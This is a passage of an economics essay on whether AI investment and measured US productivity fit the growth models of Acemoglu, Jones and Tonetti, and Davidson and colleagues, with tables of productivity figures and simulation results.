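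Both developers have made spending commitments that they can meet only if they grow rapidly. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion, including $70 billion within 12 months. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue over those 12 months would be $68 billion. OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments to the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2029, these would cost $250 billion a year, five times its current annualised revenue. Its cash of more than $130 billion would cover about six months.

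Investors were also counting on years of growth. The market-data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40–50% to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion. Its revenue would have to grow about 50–60% a year from the third quarter of 2026, similar to the pace that would bring the industry's sales to $760 billion. Anthropic then went public at about $1.5 trillion, which requires faster growth, higher margins or investors who accept a lower return.

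Storm was wrong to rule out an operating profit, at least for Anthropic, but the wider claim that AI can't justify the capital spending remains open. Revenue growth well below last year's rate would refute that claim if the growth lasted several years and competition didn't pass most of the benefit to customers through lower prices. If competition did pass on most of the benefit, AI could still raise productivity while the companies that paid for the data centres lost money.

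## Do measured productivity gains fit the models?

US output per hour grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2023 to 2025 and by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This fits models in which AI's early gains are small and contradicts any in which growth would already be explosive. AI probably accounts for only a small part of the speed-up, which began before most firms used AI much.

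### The official figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures labour productivity for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. The table combines BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for March, the BLS release for August, and the November figures in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are annualised.

| Period | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
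|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | – | 3.6% |

Revisions to quarterly productivity figures are as large as the effects many economists expect from AI. The yearly figures are steadier and don't show growth speeding up as AI spread. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic together sold only a few billion dollars of AI.

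Measured productivity growth also depends on the starting year. Productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022 because businesses increased hours by 4.0% and output by only 2.5%. Some of the later growth was a recovery from that fall. From 2021 to 2025, a period that includes both the fall and the recovery, productivity grew by an average of 1.5% a year, the same as before the pandemic.

TFP growth is harder to estimate because the estimate depends on how fast capital grew. In the production function from the first section, capital has a weight of 0.3. If capital per hour grew by 3% a year, it contributed 0.9 percentage points to labor productivity growth, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.1% in 2023, 2.1% in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. These are rough calculations, not official estimates.

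Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 in July 2026 that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026. Without TFP growth, capital per hour would have had to grow by 10% in 2024 to explain that year's 3.0% productivity growth. Data centres can't account for that much capital growth. Even in late 2026, the extra spending on them was about 1.3% of GDP a year, less than half a percent of a national capital stock worth roughly three times GDP. Mihov's calculation must therefore include something else, such as changes in workers' skills or in how intensively firms use their equipment.

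Mihov's claim about 2026 was more plausible at the time, because the latest official figure for productivity growth was then below 1%. The strong third quarter has since weakened the claim.

### Has a "harvest phase" begun?

In February 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He took this as a sign that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", in which earlier efforts produce measurable output (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend.

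The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.1%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of dates. The 2.1% compares the 2025 average with the 2024 average, while growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which carries the revised BLS figures. Brynjolfsson also wrote when forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%, but business output grew at a rate of only 1.3%.

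Productivity growth in 2025 was in line with the average since 1947, which is 2.1% a year, so the year was less unusual than it looks in comparison with the previous decade.

Brynjolfsson's argument relied on a revision to the job figures. BLS first estimated that employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, then cut that to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, output per worker was higher. But the 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate are only about 0.25% of American payroll employment, so the revision explains at most a quarter of a percentage point of productivity growth. It also doesn't show why employers needed fewer workers.

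One explanation for strong productivity growth is that there were few new workers to hire. Job creation and labour-force growth were both close to zero in 2025 (Barr, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, 2026). If demand holds up while hiring slows, firms may get more output from their existing staff, at least for a time. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics links strong productivity to slow growth in hours worked (Marketplace, *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026).

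Weak hiring can also reduce productivity. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo told Marketplace that people often change jobs to find work that suits their skills better, so productivity growth might have been faster if more people had changed jobs. The net effect is unclear, and slow hiring on its own doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone.

The evidence from individual industries is mixed too. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics points out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concludes that AI is contributing a lot. This is plausible, since AI tools have spread fastest in these industries. But technology companies overhired during the pandemic, and Mihov thinks this explains their layoffs. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found no sign of AI in the profit margins of large companies outside the "Magnificent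 7" technology firms.

The economist Alex Imas first concluded, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that gains in individual tasks were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those statistics, Imas wrote that they were showing signs of the gains. BLS then lowered its estimate of productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.6%, which weakens Imas's later conclusion.

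Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and that the recent pickup probably comes from factors that predate generative AI. The timing supports them. Growth above the 2007–2019 average was worth about $330 billion in 2024. AI could account for even half of that only if customers gained many times what they paid for it that year.

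Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told Yicai (第一财经) that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity is about 4.7% higher than it would have been at the pre-pandemic growth rate, so by Furman's estimate AI accounts for roughly a tenth of the difference.

### The effect of building data centres

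*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates how much building data centres has added to GDP. It uses FRB/US, a 284-equation model that the Federal Reserve runs for forecasting and policy analysis.

Furman first measures how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings exceeds its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that companies import 75% of what this money buys, including about 90% of the computers but only 10% of the construction. These imports count as investment, but statisticians subtract them when they calculate GDP, so about one percentage point of the 1.3 adds nothing to GDP.

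The remaining spending creates income that people spend again, while higher interest rates discourage other investment. In the simulation, GDP is about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom, and the unemployment rate is about 0.1 percentage points lower. When the simulation also includes the accompanying rise in share prices, GDP is 0.6% higher and unemployment 0.3 points lower.

Only part of the 0.3% rise in GDP is a rise in productivity, because people work more hours to produce the extra output. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in unemployment means roughly 0.1% more people at work, so output per worker rises by about 0.2%. Over the roughly two years of the boom, this adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Including the stock market makes little difference to this figure, because GDP and employment both rise by more.

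Other estimates of the boom's contribution are much higher. Wachter and Wachter cite the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, which estimates that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in GDP over the year to late 2025. The investment firm AllianceBernstein, writing in Advisor Perspectives, assumes a contribution of 1.5 percentage points in 2026. That is more than the entire increase in US data-centre spending above trend since mid-2024, even before subtracting imports, so it can't be a measure of what the boom added to American output that year.

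Furman's simulation leaves out the services the new data centres provide. If above-trend spending rose steadily from zero to 1.3% of GDP, it totalled about 1.5% of GDP, or roughly 1.2% after depreciation. The user cost in Wachter and Wachter's model is 40 cents per dollar of capital. At that rate, the remaining capital would have to produce services worth about 0.5% of GDP a year. That would add another 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth in labour productivity, but nothing to TFP.

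This is probably too high for now, because current AI sales seem too low to cover the user cost. Furman finds that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The economy therefore gained less capital overall than the number of new data centres suggests.

If the new machines earned nothing, statisticians would still count them as capital, so measured TFP would be about 0.5% lower. A rapid build-out can therefore lower measured TFP for a while even if AI has made no firm less efficient.

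### From faster tasks to more output

Software development is the best place to look for efficiency gains, since programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The company counted merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into its software.

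Accepted changes per engineer rose 2.31-fold, counting months in which an engineer produced none. The share of changes later reversed didn't rise, so engineers do not seem to have met the target by submitting work that failed.

AI explains only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared the same developers before and after they adopted AI, they found that monthly output jumped by about 27%, then grew further as the developers used AI more. Much of the remaining increase happened across the whole company in early 2026. Their method counts company-wide changes as effects of time, so it can't separate the effect of a better AI model that everyone received at once from the effect of the order to produce more. AI's full effect is therefore probably larger than 27% but smaller than the 2.31-fold increase.

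The extra output was also expensive. Changes per developer rose about 1.7-fold while spending on AI tools per change rose more than tenfold, which implies that tool spending per developer rose at least 17-fold. That figure excludes one of the tools and the time people spent reviewing the code. Developers may also have split their work into smaller changes, since the company had told them to double the count. The number of accepted changes measures activity rather than the value of what customers pay for.

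According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Weak links can explain a gap of this size. Suppose that coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while testing, design and review take as long as before. The time needed for a release falls to

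0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, developers could produce only 56% more. The 36% is the value that fits the two results, not something the researchers measured, and releases may also have become larger or better. But the calculation shows how a near-tripling in one task can be compatible with a modest gain in the final product.

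The gain is smaller still across the whole economy. Producing 30% more with the same staff reduces the labour needed per release by 23%. If programming accounted for 3% of all labour costs, this would save 0.7% of those costs, or about 0.4% of output. Larger effects require gains in many other occupations.

Yotzov and colleagues looked for productivity gains in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Researchers at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University carried out the survey between November 2025 and January 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of the firms used AI. But 80% had seen no effect on productivity, according to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026), and executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They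 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years.

Adoption rates are a poor guide to these effects because a firm counts as a user whether it has automated a department or bought a few subscriptions. Time spent using AI is a better measure. Surveys also evidently define adoption differently, since Wells cites a Stanford figure of 78% of businesses for 2024, while this later survey found 69%.

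American executives report better results than the four-country average, but their accounts are hard to confirm. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. An earlier Fortune report (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that found the same gap and attributed it to a delay between using AI and earning more revenue. Another possible explanation is that workers don't spend all the time they save on more work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns that some estimates assume they do.

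### Acemoglu's estimate with newer figures

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate provides a simple way to turn gains on tasks into gains for the economy. When AI makes a task cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the task's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage saving. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable in 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments suggested that AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27%, and labour made up about 57% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving was about 15%. The gain in TFP is then

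0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%.

The table repeats the calculation with 2026 figures for the labour saving and the share of tasks where firms use AI. It keeps Acemoglu's 20% and 57%.

| Assumption | Share of affected tasks using AI | Labour saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Only firms that report an effect; saving from software releases | 20% | 23% | 0.5% |
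| All firms that use AI; saving from software releases | 69% | 23% | 1.8% |
| All firms that use AI; output per worker doubles | 69% | 50% | 3.9% |

The second row is the most realistic for today. The third and fourth assume that a firm with any AI uses it on every suitable task, which can't be true if executives use it for 1.5 hours a week. Those hours are about 4% of a working week, close to the 4.6% of tasks in Acemoglu's original calculation, although executives may not be typical of their staff.

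A gain of 0.5% matches Furman's estimate of AI's total contribution since 2019. Both figures are rough, and even the second row may be too high because it doesn't subtract what firms pay for AI. But if that row is about right, the economy has already achieved most of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years, and his estimate will prove too low unless adoption almost stops.

The assumption that AI can affect 20% of tasks is also outdated, because it comes from judgements about the AI systems of 2023 and current systems can do far more. If the share were 40%, every gain in the table would double. The method also counts only savings on existing tasks. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains executives reported came mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from lower costs, so this method would miss much of them.

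### Comparing the models with the data

The table shows several predictions, converted into extra growth per year. For comparison, productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 0.6 percentage points above its 2007–2019 average.

| Source | Prediction | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% higher TFP over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | 1.4% higher productivity over three years | 0.5 points |
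| Furman | Productivity growth rises from 1.5% to about 2.5% | 1.0 points |
| Wachter and Wachter, moderate scenario | 5.4% higher GDP by 2030 | 1.3 points from mid-2026 |

The effect Acemoglu predicts, 0.07 points a year, is too small to detect when revisions change a single quarter's growth by more than a percentage point. The observed increase of 0.6 points doesn't refute his prediction, because most of that increase could have other causes.

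The executives' forecast is close to the observed increase, but this is weak support because they were forecasting future gains from AI. Most of them had seen no effect by early 2026, although national productivity had already been growing at about this rate for three years.

Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario requires faster productivity growth than the economy has achieved so far. If productivity would grow by 1.5% a year without AI, it has to grow by about 2.8% a year from mid-2026 to 2030. If the rate without AI has risen to 2%, the required rate is 3.3%. The third quarter's 3.6% growth would be enough if it continued, but growth was also above 5% in one quarter of 2025 and fell below 2% in the next.

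GATE's projection of 23% growth in 2027 depends on investment that never took place. American businesses increased their output by about 2% in the year to late 2026, and no plausible error in the official figures is large enough to hide the early stage of such a boom.

Automation should also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, lowering labour's share of business output. That share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, which Times of Oman reports is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Prices explain much of the recent fall. In the second quarter, the price of business output rose at an annual rate of 7.0% while hourly pay rose at 2.7%, according to the August BLS release, so labour's share would have fallen even without productivity growth.

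### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2021 that a major new technology can make measured productivity dip and then climb, tracing a J shape on a graph. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies their idea to AI. Firms that adopt the technology have to train people, reorganise work and prepare data. These efforts are investments because they will raise output later, but statisticians often record the wages without the value of what the staff create. Measured output is therefore too low while firms are investing and grows unusually fast once the benefits arrive.

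For example, suppose measured output starts at 100 and unmeasured investment at 1, and their sum grows by 3% a year while hours stay the same.

| Year | Unmeasured investment | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from 1 to 2 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | Stays at 2 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | Falls from 2 to 1 | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Unmeasured investment makes measured growth too low only while that investment is rising relative to the rest of the economy, and has almost no effect when it is high but steady. Spending on data centres doesn't create a J-curve of this kind, because the national accounts already include it.

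The time workers spend using AI limits how much growth the statistics could be missing. Executives use AI for about 4% of a 40-hour week. If all workers began doing the same in 2023, and all of this time went to training and experimentation with no immediate output, the unmeasured investment would be worth about 2% of business output, given labour's 53% share. This would have reduced measured growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year over three years.

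That would be enough to hide several times the yearly gains Acemoglu estimates, or about half of those in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario. It is also close to the maximum, because people use AI mostly to do ordinary work. Some firms have teams working out how to apply AI, which could raise the figure, but not by enough to hide explosive growth. Unmeasured investment would have to rise by about $7 trillion to hide 20 percentage points of growth in a single year.

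Furman's description of American firms fits the early part of a J-curve. In the interview with 第一财经, he divided them into three groups. Some have become less productive because they employ many people to explore AI, with little result so far. Most have not seriously applied AI. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. If those firms produced a tenth of all output and had become 10% more productive, they would have raised national productivity by 1%, before subtracting the first group's losses.

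This account is hard to reconcile with Brynjolfsson's harvest phase. If most firms have yet to start, their unmeasured investment should keep rising and holding down measured growth for years. A harvest could begin early in a few industries, such as software, but national productivity should then be growing faster than in 2024, and it is growing more slowly.

The comparison with computers is more favourable to Brynjolfsson. San Francisco Fed researchers quoted by Fortune note that the productivity boom of the mid-1990s was not visible in the data when it began. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), treats AI as plausibly a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internal combustion engine, but leaves open whether it will speed up productivity as they did. The earlier booms followed long delays, but not every delay ends in a boom. Slok says "Maybe there is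 a J‑curve effect" and "Maybe not", allowing for either outcome with AI.

The J-curve can explain almost any disappointing figure unless its supporters commit to a date, but two of its predictions can be tested. First, firms that invested heavily in using AI in 2023–2025 should come to produce more per hour than similar firms that did not. If they are no further ahead by 2029 or 2030, the investment was probably wasted. Second, once firms stop increasing the time they spend on training and reorganisation, measured national productivity growth should rise to the true rate, as in the second year of the example. If it stays at 1.5–2%, there were no large hidden gains.

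## Do models with slow early growth fit better?

Models with slow early growth come much closer to measured productivity than *GATE* does. In the main simulation by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output per person grows by about 2.1% in 2026, which matches the latest yearly growth in US output per hour. But they built the simulation to start from growth of about 2%, so the match is weak evidence for their model. The model also doesn't represent AI investment separately, so it can't be compared with the AI investment boom.

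### Tasks as weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a fixed set of tasks that the economy always needs, such as tilling soil or managing a factory. Either a machine or a worker can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Total output is

Y = Z × (sum of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Z covers other influences on productivity. The draft of March 2026 sets σ at 0.3, about half the value in *GATE*, so scarce tasks hold back output more.

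Machines here include combine harvesters and spreadsheets as well as AI. By this definition, the US economy had automated 81% of its tasks by 2023, up from 33% in 1950.

Firms automate a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain grows later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6% a year faster than the worker's and the prices of machines and labour don't change, after 19 years the task costs half as much to do by machine as by hiring a worker.

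### Growth accounting since 1950

Jones and Tonetti split past TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The first part, general improvement, is the growth of Z plus the rate at which people get better at their tasks. The second part is the extra gain from having machines do some of the work.

To separate the two, they needed to know how quickly firms had automated tasks. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. Its estimates imply that American private businesses automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

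As in *GATE*, automation raises output per worker by concentrating people on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this effect is 1.7% / (1 − 0.3) = 2.4% a year. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year, so the concentration of workers explains all of it and general improvement was about −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income, which means that machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers:

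1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

This is a lower bound if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti think they do, because work that people find hard, such as complex calculation, is often easy for machines.

They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the machines would still have been doing only the same third of the work.

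These results depend heavily on the estimates from Deep Research. If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the gap between machines and workers shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the main finding disappears. The instructions may have pushed the estimated rate up, since they asked for tasks that existed in 1950 and warned against leaving out those that machines now do entirely. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the "weak link" in their results.

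### What if software were free?

Suppose machines could supply one group of tasks in unlimited quantity while everything else stayed the same. If the economy spends a share s of GDP on those tasks, output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With infinite software and σ at 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Americans would still have to make, move and sell everything else. Jones (2026) uses this example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* to explain weak links to a general audience. In an essay of the same name, Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

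Making a task free raises GDP by the task's share of GDP only when σ is 0.5. The table shows the gain for other values of σ. It also shows the gain if all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer became free, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work | The same, if displaced workers move to other tasks |
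|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 84% | 176% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 406% |

The paper's example assumes that everyone who used to do the automated work becomes idle. The last column, which isn't in the paper, assumes they move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, which makes the exponent 1/(1 − σ), as in the toy model in the first section. This hardly changes the gain for software, but quadruples it for cognitive work at σ = 0.3. Many workers, such as accountants who became electricians, would be less productive in their new tasks, so the true gain is probably between the paper's figure and the higher one in the last column.

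The value of σ matters as much, and it has fallen over time. An earlier draft, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, used 0.5 for this example and got a gain of 50% from free cognitive work. The March draft uses 0.3. A later version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

### Computing's share of income

Jones and Tonetti argue for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. They note that studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

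The other reason is that the share of income going to the owners of computers in American private business has not risen with computing power. It rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it as its price fell that its share would have risen. Instead, its price fell faster than its quantity grew, as the model predicts when σ is below 1.

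The series comes from official data released in December 2024, before most of the AI spending, and AI companies are betting that the trend will reverse. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, the five big technology companies' capital has to earn about $615 billion a year more by the end of 2027 than it did in 2022. That is 1.9% of US GDP. If all of it counted as American computing income, computing's share would rise to almost 5%, well above the dot-com peak. (Some of the income would come from abroad, and some would pay for buildings.)

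Computing's share can rise even with weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share falls when better computers do the same tasks as before, but rises when computers take over new tasks quickly enough. The latter may have happened in the late 1990s. A sustained rise after 2025 would suggest that AI is doing more than making existing computer work cheaper.

### The simulated future

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant fraction of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines a lot and workers slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on research. Ideas also become harder to find. After the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

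They run a slower and a faster version of the model. In the slower one, machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole, which is 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Jones calls the faster version "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

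The simulations start in 2020. In Jones's May 2026 slides, which are newer than the March draft, growth at the slower speed rises from 2.0% to 2.3% in 2040 and 2.6% in 2060. At the faster speed, it rises from 4.7% to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income per person at the faster speed is then 3.2 times what it would be in 2040 with steady 2% growth.

Each version has three variants: people always have to do a few tasks, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the slower speed, the variants' paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. In the long run, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if some tasks always need a person, it falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

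The table shows how the results changed over four months.

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over workers, all sectors | At least 5 points | At least 3 points | – |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Essentially all | At least 87% | – |
| Extra output in 2040, slower speed | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Extra output in 2060, slower speed | 19% | 13% | 15% |
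| Growth in 2040, faster speed | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The projections for the early years barely changed, but those for later years did. Jones's projected gain for 2080 fell from 55% in February to 38% in May. The long-run conclusion also changed. Growth can explode only if the strength of the feedback loop is above 1. That strength was above 1 in January, but in the March draft it is 0.95 at the slower speed and 2.06 at the faster one.

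With a strength of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at

0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19% a year.

At 0.90, growth would settle at 9%. The 0.95 assumes that capital's share of income settles at about 36%. If it stayed at its 2023 level of 42%, the same formula would give about 1.16, and growth would explode. In this model, historical data are therefore a fairly good guide to the next twenty years but a poor one to the distant future.

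Part of the early acceleration is unrelated to AI. In the March draft, factors other than automation and better workers initially reduce growth by 0.6 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag slowly fades to zero. Removing it would add at least 0.6 points to growth, which is more than the whole 0.5-point acceleration between 2020 and 2060, so the size of the acceleration depends heavily on how quickly the drag fades.

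### When automating research makes growth explosive

Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric model, has since studied the research loop with three economists. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), divides research into several sectors, such as software, and discoveries in one sector can help the others.

Ideas become harder to find, so without automation, progress eventually depends on adding more researchers. Automation can offset this through two loops. In the technological loop, better technology does more research, in its own sector and in others. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

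A simplified case with one research sector shows why both loops matter. Suppose that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by 0.8%. If AI does all the research, 1% better technology also means 1% more research effort. The strength of the loop is 0.8, so progress slows. Now suppose that 1% better technology also raises output by 0.4%, which pays for 0.4% more computing power for research. Research effort then rises by 1.4% and the strength becomes

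1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12.

Neither loop is enough on its own in this example, but together they produce an explosion.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. This leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that output heads towards infinity. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough.

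Such growth is unspectacular for most of the period. A standard equation for explosive growth, which Jones and Tonetti use to explain their own faster case, gives the time to the explosion as

T = 1 / ((strength − 1) × initial growth rate),

and the growth rate after t years as the initial rate divided by (1 − t/T). Halfway to the explosion, growth has only doubled. After 90% of the time, it is ten times the initial rate.

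The same equation helps explain how one model can reach an explosion in six years while the other takes decades. Jones and Tonetti's faster case begins with output growth of 4.2% and a strength of 2.06, which gives 23 years. Their full simulation takes about 40 years because the last human tasks slow growth. Software improves much faster than output grows. If its efficiency grows by 70% a year, as *GATE* assumes, a strength of 1.24 would produce an explosion in software in about six years. This calculation uses only one equation, and an explosion in software would still have to spread to the rest of the economy.

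The two models also differ in which work AI can automate first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI can't automate software research any sooner than it automates kindergarten teaching. Davidson and colleagues' model allows AI to automate software research first. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the two papers on whether bottlenecks prevent a singularity, but Jones and Tonetti's model also produces one at the faster automation speed, unless some tasks always need a person. The main disagreement is about how quickly automation will advance.

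The six-year figure is a forecast that assumes AI has completely taken over software research, and the simulation doesn't show when this will happen. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the research loop was weaker than a self-sustaining acceleration needs, which suggests that AI had not completely taken over software research when they wrote.

### Observed investment in a climate model

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, published in August 2026, presents DICE-AI, which adds AI to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later production.

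DICE-AI uses observed AI investment for 2013–2024, so matching that spending is not evidence for the model. The researchers chose scenarios that differ in how the spending affects productivity, and the investment data can't show which one is right.

The series also ends just before the largest increases in spending. Adding the spending of 2025 and 2026 would test which scenarios still produce believable productivity growth.

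### What does each model get right?

| Model | Main facts used to set it up | Treatment of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Capital's share of income and the automated share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023 | Always 20% of output, for capital of all kinds |
| Davidson and colleagues | Trends in AI progress | Higher output pays for more research |
| DICE-AI | AI investment in 2013–2024 | Copied from the data up to 2024 |

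Jones and Tonetti's model fits seventy years of slow growth largely because they chose its parameters to match that growth. A better test would be to set the parameters using data up to 2000, then compare the simulation with later data.

Their own figures allow a rough version of this test. In the model, automation speeds up as ideas accumulate. The estimates from Deep Research imply that firms automated 1.6% of the remaining human tasks a year between 1950 and 1975, 1.9% between 1975 and 2000, and 1.7% between 2000 and 2023. The predicted acceleration isn't visible in the most recent period. It is slow enough that chance or measurement error could hide it, but the historical record doesn't confirm it.

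We can already test the faster simulation, because it implies growth of about 6% in 2026, almost three times the growth in measured productivity. It has already failed as a description of the economy since 2020. But Jones presents it as a "what if", and someone who expects AI to transform the economy could move the starting date to 2026 or later.

Neither version predicts the investment boom, because both assume that investment is always 20% of output. Companies in the model can't respond to better AI by building more data centres. This assumption is more realistic for the US economy as a whole than it sounds, since Furman found that other private investment fell as a share of GDP while spending on data centres rose. But it means the model can't explain why the big technology companies' capex rose fivefold in three years.

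The spending on data centres could pay off even on the slower path, without any visible acceleration in growth. That path raises output by less than 1% above trend by 2030, whereas Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment needs about 5% to pay off, but the 5% can include growth that is already part of the trend. Jones suggests that past inventions such as electricity and the computer may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. If AI is the next invention of this kind, it could supply a large part of the 8–9% by which output per person would grow on trend between 2026 and 2030.

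### Does automation arrive too late?

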